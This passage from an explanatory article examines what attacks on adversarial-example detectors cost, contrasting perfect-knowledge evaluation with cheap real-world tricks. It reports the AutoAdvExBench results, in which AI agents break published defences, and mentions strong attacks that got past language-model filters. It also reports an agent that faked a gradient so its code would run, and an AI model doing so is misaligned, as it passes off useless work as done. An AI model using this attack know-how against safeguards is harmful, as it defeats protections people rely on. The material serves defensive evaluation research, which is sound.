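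The results for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector are not suspicious in this way. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its three error rates (7%, 5.6% and 57%) imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 30%. The figure is probably no higher than 43%, since the attack presumably fools the undefended classifier on nearly every image. The leaderboard's best classifier reaches 73.71% at the full 8/255, rather than at half that budget, and is also slightly more accurate on clean images.

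Bunzel finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. If each rejected clean image counts as an error, a detector with a 5% false positive rate loses nearly as much accuracy, so even if it worked, it would have little advantage over the robust classifiers in clean accuracy.

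## What an attack costs in computing time and skill

To get past a detector, an attacker has to design an attack that suits it, get the detector's code working, and run the attack. The attacker has to run the attack again for every image and get new code working for every new detector. Only the first attacker has to design the attack, because others can copy it once someone publishes it.

### Running, design and engineering

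Running an attack is usually the least demanding part of the work. Bryniarski and colleagues carried out all their 2021 attacks on a single GPU, the kind of processor that normally runs neural networks. The attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet. The ImageNet detector, which uses steganalysis, processes only one image per second, so 100 gradient steps on each of 100 images would take nearly three hours. To save computing time, the team tried only orthogonal steps on it.

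The program was also simple, since selective and orthogonal steps change only a few lines of ordinary PGD. But someone first had to work out why attacks on a weighted sum kept wasting perturbation. A laboratory with one GPU could presumably have run the 2021 attack in 2019, when the steganalysis detector appeared, if anyone had thought of it.

The engineering took more work because the steganalysis detector was written in Matlab, and Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote it in PyTorch, the software they used for their attacks.

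Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) met this problem on a larger scale when they collected defences for *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break them. They found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could get the code running for only 46. Most of the rest didn't work after a few hours of effort, often because the code needed outdated libraries or came without instructions for installing it or training the model. They stress that this doesn't mean the papers are wrong.

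Skilled attackers' time is also scarce. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, but they count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so published papers tend to attack eight to thirteen at once. A detector may remain unbroken because nobody with the right skills has tried to break it.

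More computing time helps an attack less than a better design does. In the tests of GraphRectify, the joint attack was easier to detect when it took 100 steps than when it took one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar limit for an attack that uses gradients to find promising changes to a file and then tries many of them. Trying more changes at each step helped only up to a point.

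### The case against limiting computing time

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that an evaluation should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence may rely on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, but only if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They don't regard a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

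If a detector makes a five-minute attack take a thousand times as long, the attacker needs three and a half days on one GPU, or less than an hour on 100 GPUs. By comparison, trying every 128-bit encryption key at a trillion keys per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Nasr and colleagues used strong attacks with large budgets to get past 12 published defences for language models, including filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers for the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

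An attack that defeats a detector counts as a break even if it is slow. A failed attack of 100 steps is weak evidence that the detector is robust, because an attack with more steps or a better loss might succeed.

The argument is especially strong for published detectors, because most of their protection has come from the effort needed to design an attack. Bryniarski and colleagues released their attack code, so anyone who wants to evade those four detectors can now skip that work. With a cipher, by contrast, every attacker has to repeat the computation for each new key.

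### Attackers who use cheaper means

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals want a result for the least money and effort, so they will choose a gradient attack only if nothing simpler works. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two reports for the term "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

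They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most common targets. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of them by eye, stopping when they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping the logo (20). Some pages combined several of these.

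This shows that methods that take little computing time or skill are common and can confuse a real detector, but it is weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. A good adversarial example can make a model confident in the wrong answer, so the page would not have been among the uncertain cases. People inspecting pages by eye also wouldn't reliably find changes of a few brightness levels. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell for certain how an attacker made a page. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

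They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that optimising an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious pattern. Many detectors look for such patterns, so a detector could make such a tool harder to build even if it failed a perfect-knowledge test.

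Human effort is hard to measure, as a 2021 contest illustrates. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors passed them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed it for every page and every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had sent:

| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
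| 2 | 343 | – |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winning attack used the fewest queries but may have been among those that took the most working time. Even the number of days is only a rough guide to working time, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.

Most research doesn't count this kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating that effort from the hours it takes to write an attack's code, for example by using the programmers' record of changes.

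Attacking a real system takes further work that a test of one model leaves out. At Facebook, a post has to get past checks for automated activity, fake accounts and suspicious behaviour before it reaches a content classifier, the last line of defence. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the simplest attacks on network intrusion detectors are also the most practical, because outsiders can't see the detector's gradients and have no intended way to query it.

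An attacker without gradients can still make random changes and keep the best, which is how *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* models such an attacker. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all the threat models it examined apply in practice, although researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really would.

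### What the two positions allow a developer to claim

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge who can break any system. They argue that companies, which have to pay for security tests, can reasonably start with the threats they are most likely to meet.

Nasr and colleagues' standard suits the claim that a detector is robust. Apruzzese and colleagues' view allows a narrower claim, that a detector stops the attacks a particular company can expect. This narrower claim needs its own test. Blurring a logo can change pixels by far more than 8/255, and a detector that has learned the pattern of PGD images may not detect the change. FGSM's low computing requirements don't make it a good substitute for the simple tricks that criminals use.

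The narrower claim also raises the question of whether the detector is worth its cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work this out for robust classifiers. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a robust classifier gives up. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary classifier, none fools the robust one, and all errors cost the same. The two classifiers then break even when

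A·p = z

If an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust classifier has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the extra cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one, but they grant that the answer changes if an attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, as when the money from a fraudulent loan disappears abroad.

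The same reasoning works for a detector, whose main running cost is false alarms. If every attack it misses succeeds, the detector breaks even when

p·TPR·(cost of an attack) = (1 − p)·FPR·(cost of a false alarm)

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. A detector that catches every attack at a false positive rate of 5% is worth running if a successful attack does more than about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the detector catches only 39% of attacks, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's did under their L∞ attack, a successful attack has to do about 128 times as much harm.

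The true positive rate in this formula should be based on the attackers the detector actually faces. A company that expects only crude attacks may be right to use a rate higher than 39%, but this assumes that the attackers won't improve. If an automated tool reduces the computing time and skill needed for better attacks, the true positive rate could fall just as the share of attacks rises.

### AutoAdvExBench

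*AutoAdvExBench* measures how much of the work of breaking defences AI agents can do. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from the 46 papers whose code the researchers got running. Some of these defences detect and reject adversarial examples, while others try to classify them correctly or clean them up first. The benchmark also includes 24 "homework" defences from a Google course, which use ideas from the literature but have much simpler code.

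In the benchmark, an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return copies altered by no more than a fixed amount, which is 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. There is no limit on computing time, cost or failed attempts, though reporting them is encouraged. In a simple count of broken defences, a defence is included if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

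General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini, Rando and colleagues built one for the task. It works through four stages:

1. Forward pass: write a program that takes an image and returns the defended model's class probabilities.
2. Gradients: make every part of that program differentiable, if necessary by replacing steps that aren't.
3. FGSM: take a single step, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
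4. PGD: extend the attack to many steps and return the resulting images.

The table shows how many of the 51 published defences each language model got through each stage in the version from March 2025:

| Language model | Forward pass | Gradients | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
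| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

(The paper elsewhere gives nine broken defences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

The best agent failed on 40 defences, half of them in the first stage, before it had started an attack. Many defences alter the image with complicated Python code that is hard to rewrite as operations on blocks of numbers. For some randomised defences, the agent had a correct program but rejected it because the outputs didn't match exactly.

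The agent failed at the second stage on nine more defences, and at the third stage on another nine. In one of these cases, it reached a step without a usable gradient and made one up, returning the sum of the image's pixels. The program ran and the gradient wasn't zero, but it was useless for finding adversarial examples. The agent failed at the last stage on only two defences, because it never found a way around gradient masking.

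Engineering was therefore the main obstacle for these agents, and two other results support this. In early experiments, giving an agent the paper that described the defence didn't help, because the agent got stuck before the description would have been useful. And no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Old code can therefore make a defence look strong in an automated test until someone rewrites the code.

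Giving an agent a paper that described a successful attack on the defence also made little difference. Carlini, Rando and colleagues conclude that the models weren't yet sophisticated enough to make full use of the paper.

The attempts cost an average of $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, and testing all 75 defences took between 24 and 56 hours on a machine with one modest GPU. If those averages hold for the 51 published defences, each break cost about $4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $64 with o1, including the failed attempts. These figures exclude the hours people had spent building the agent and getting the defences to run.

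### Agents since then

By July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference, the results had improved:

| Agent | Homework defences broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March version) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, released less than a year apart, did almost equally well on the homework defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many published ones. So most of the improvement was in handling messy code, which had been the main obstacle.

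No newer scores on this benchmark seem to be public. Models have become much more capable since mid-2025, so the 37% is probably a minimum for agents in late 2026.

Later work has tested parts of the job separately. In the clinical audits from July 2026, Eniolade gave agents a working model and written instructions, so they did not have to design an attack or repair old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of its runs for $12, about 67 cents each, and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 for $8, about 44 cents each. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 for $27. In the other seven, it stopped early, submitted an empty file or made an arithmetic mistake when combining the scores. Writing a standard attack from clear instructions is now cheap and routine, at least when the attacked model is small, as it was here.

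Agents can also help design attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented algorithms for attacking language models, and that these algorithms beat more than 30 earlier methods under a fixed computing budget. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on detectors of adversarial images, but the task looks suitable for agents. A program can check in minutes whether an altered image fools the classifier and passes the detector, so an agent can try one loss function after another without a person judging the results.

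Cheaper design changes which targets are worth attacking. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda describes a simple model from another 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues:

value of an exploit = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit

An exploit that earns $5 per victim needs 2,000 victims to break even if it takes $10,000 of a specialist's time to build, but only ten if an AI agent can build it for $50. Small companies with unusual detectors have had some protection because specialists could earn more elsewhere. Cheap agents could remove that protection, though the attacker would still need a copy of the detector or some way to query it.

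Developers can run the same agents on their own detectors before they publish. An automated attack costs a few dollars per attempt, far less than a specialist, and a successful one proves that the detector can be evaded, since anyone can check the images. If the attack fails, the developers should report which stage the agent reached. An agent that never got the detector's code to run hasn't tested the detector, and one that stopped at a useless gradient may only have found gradient masking.
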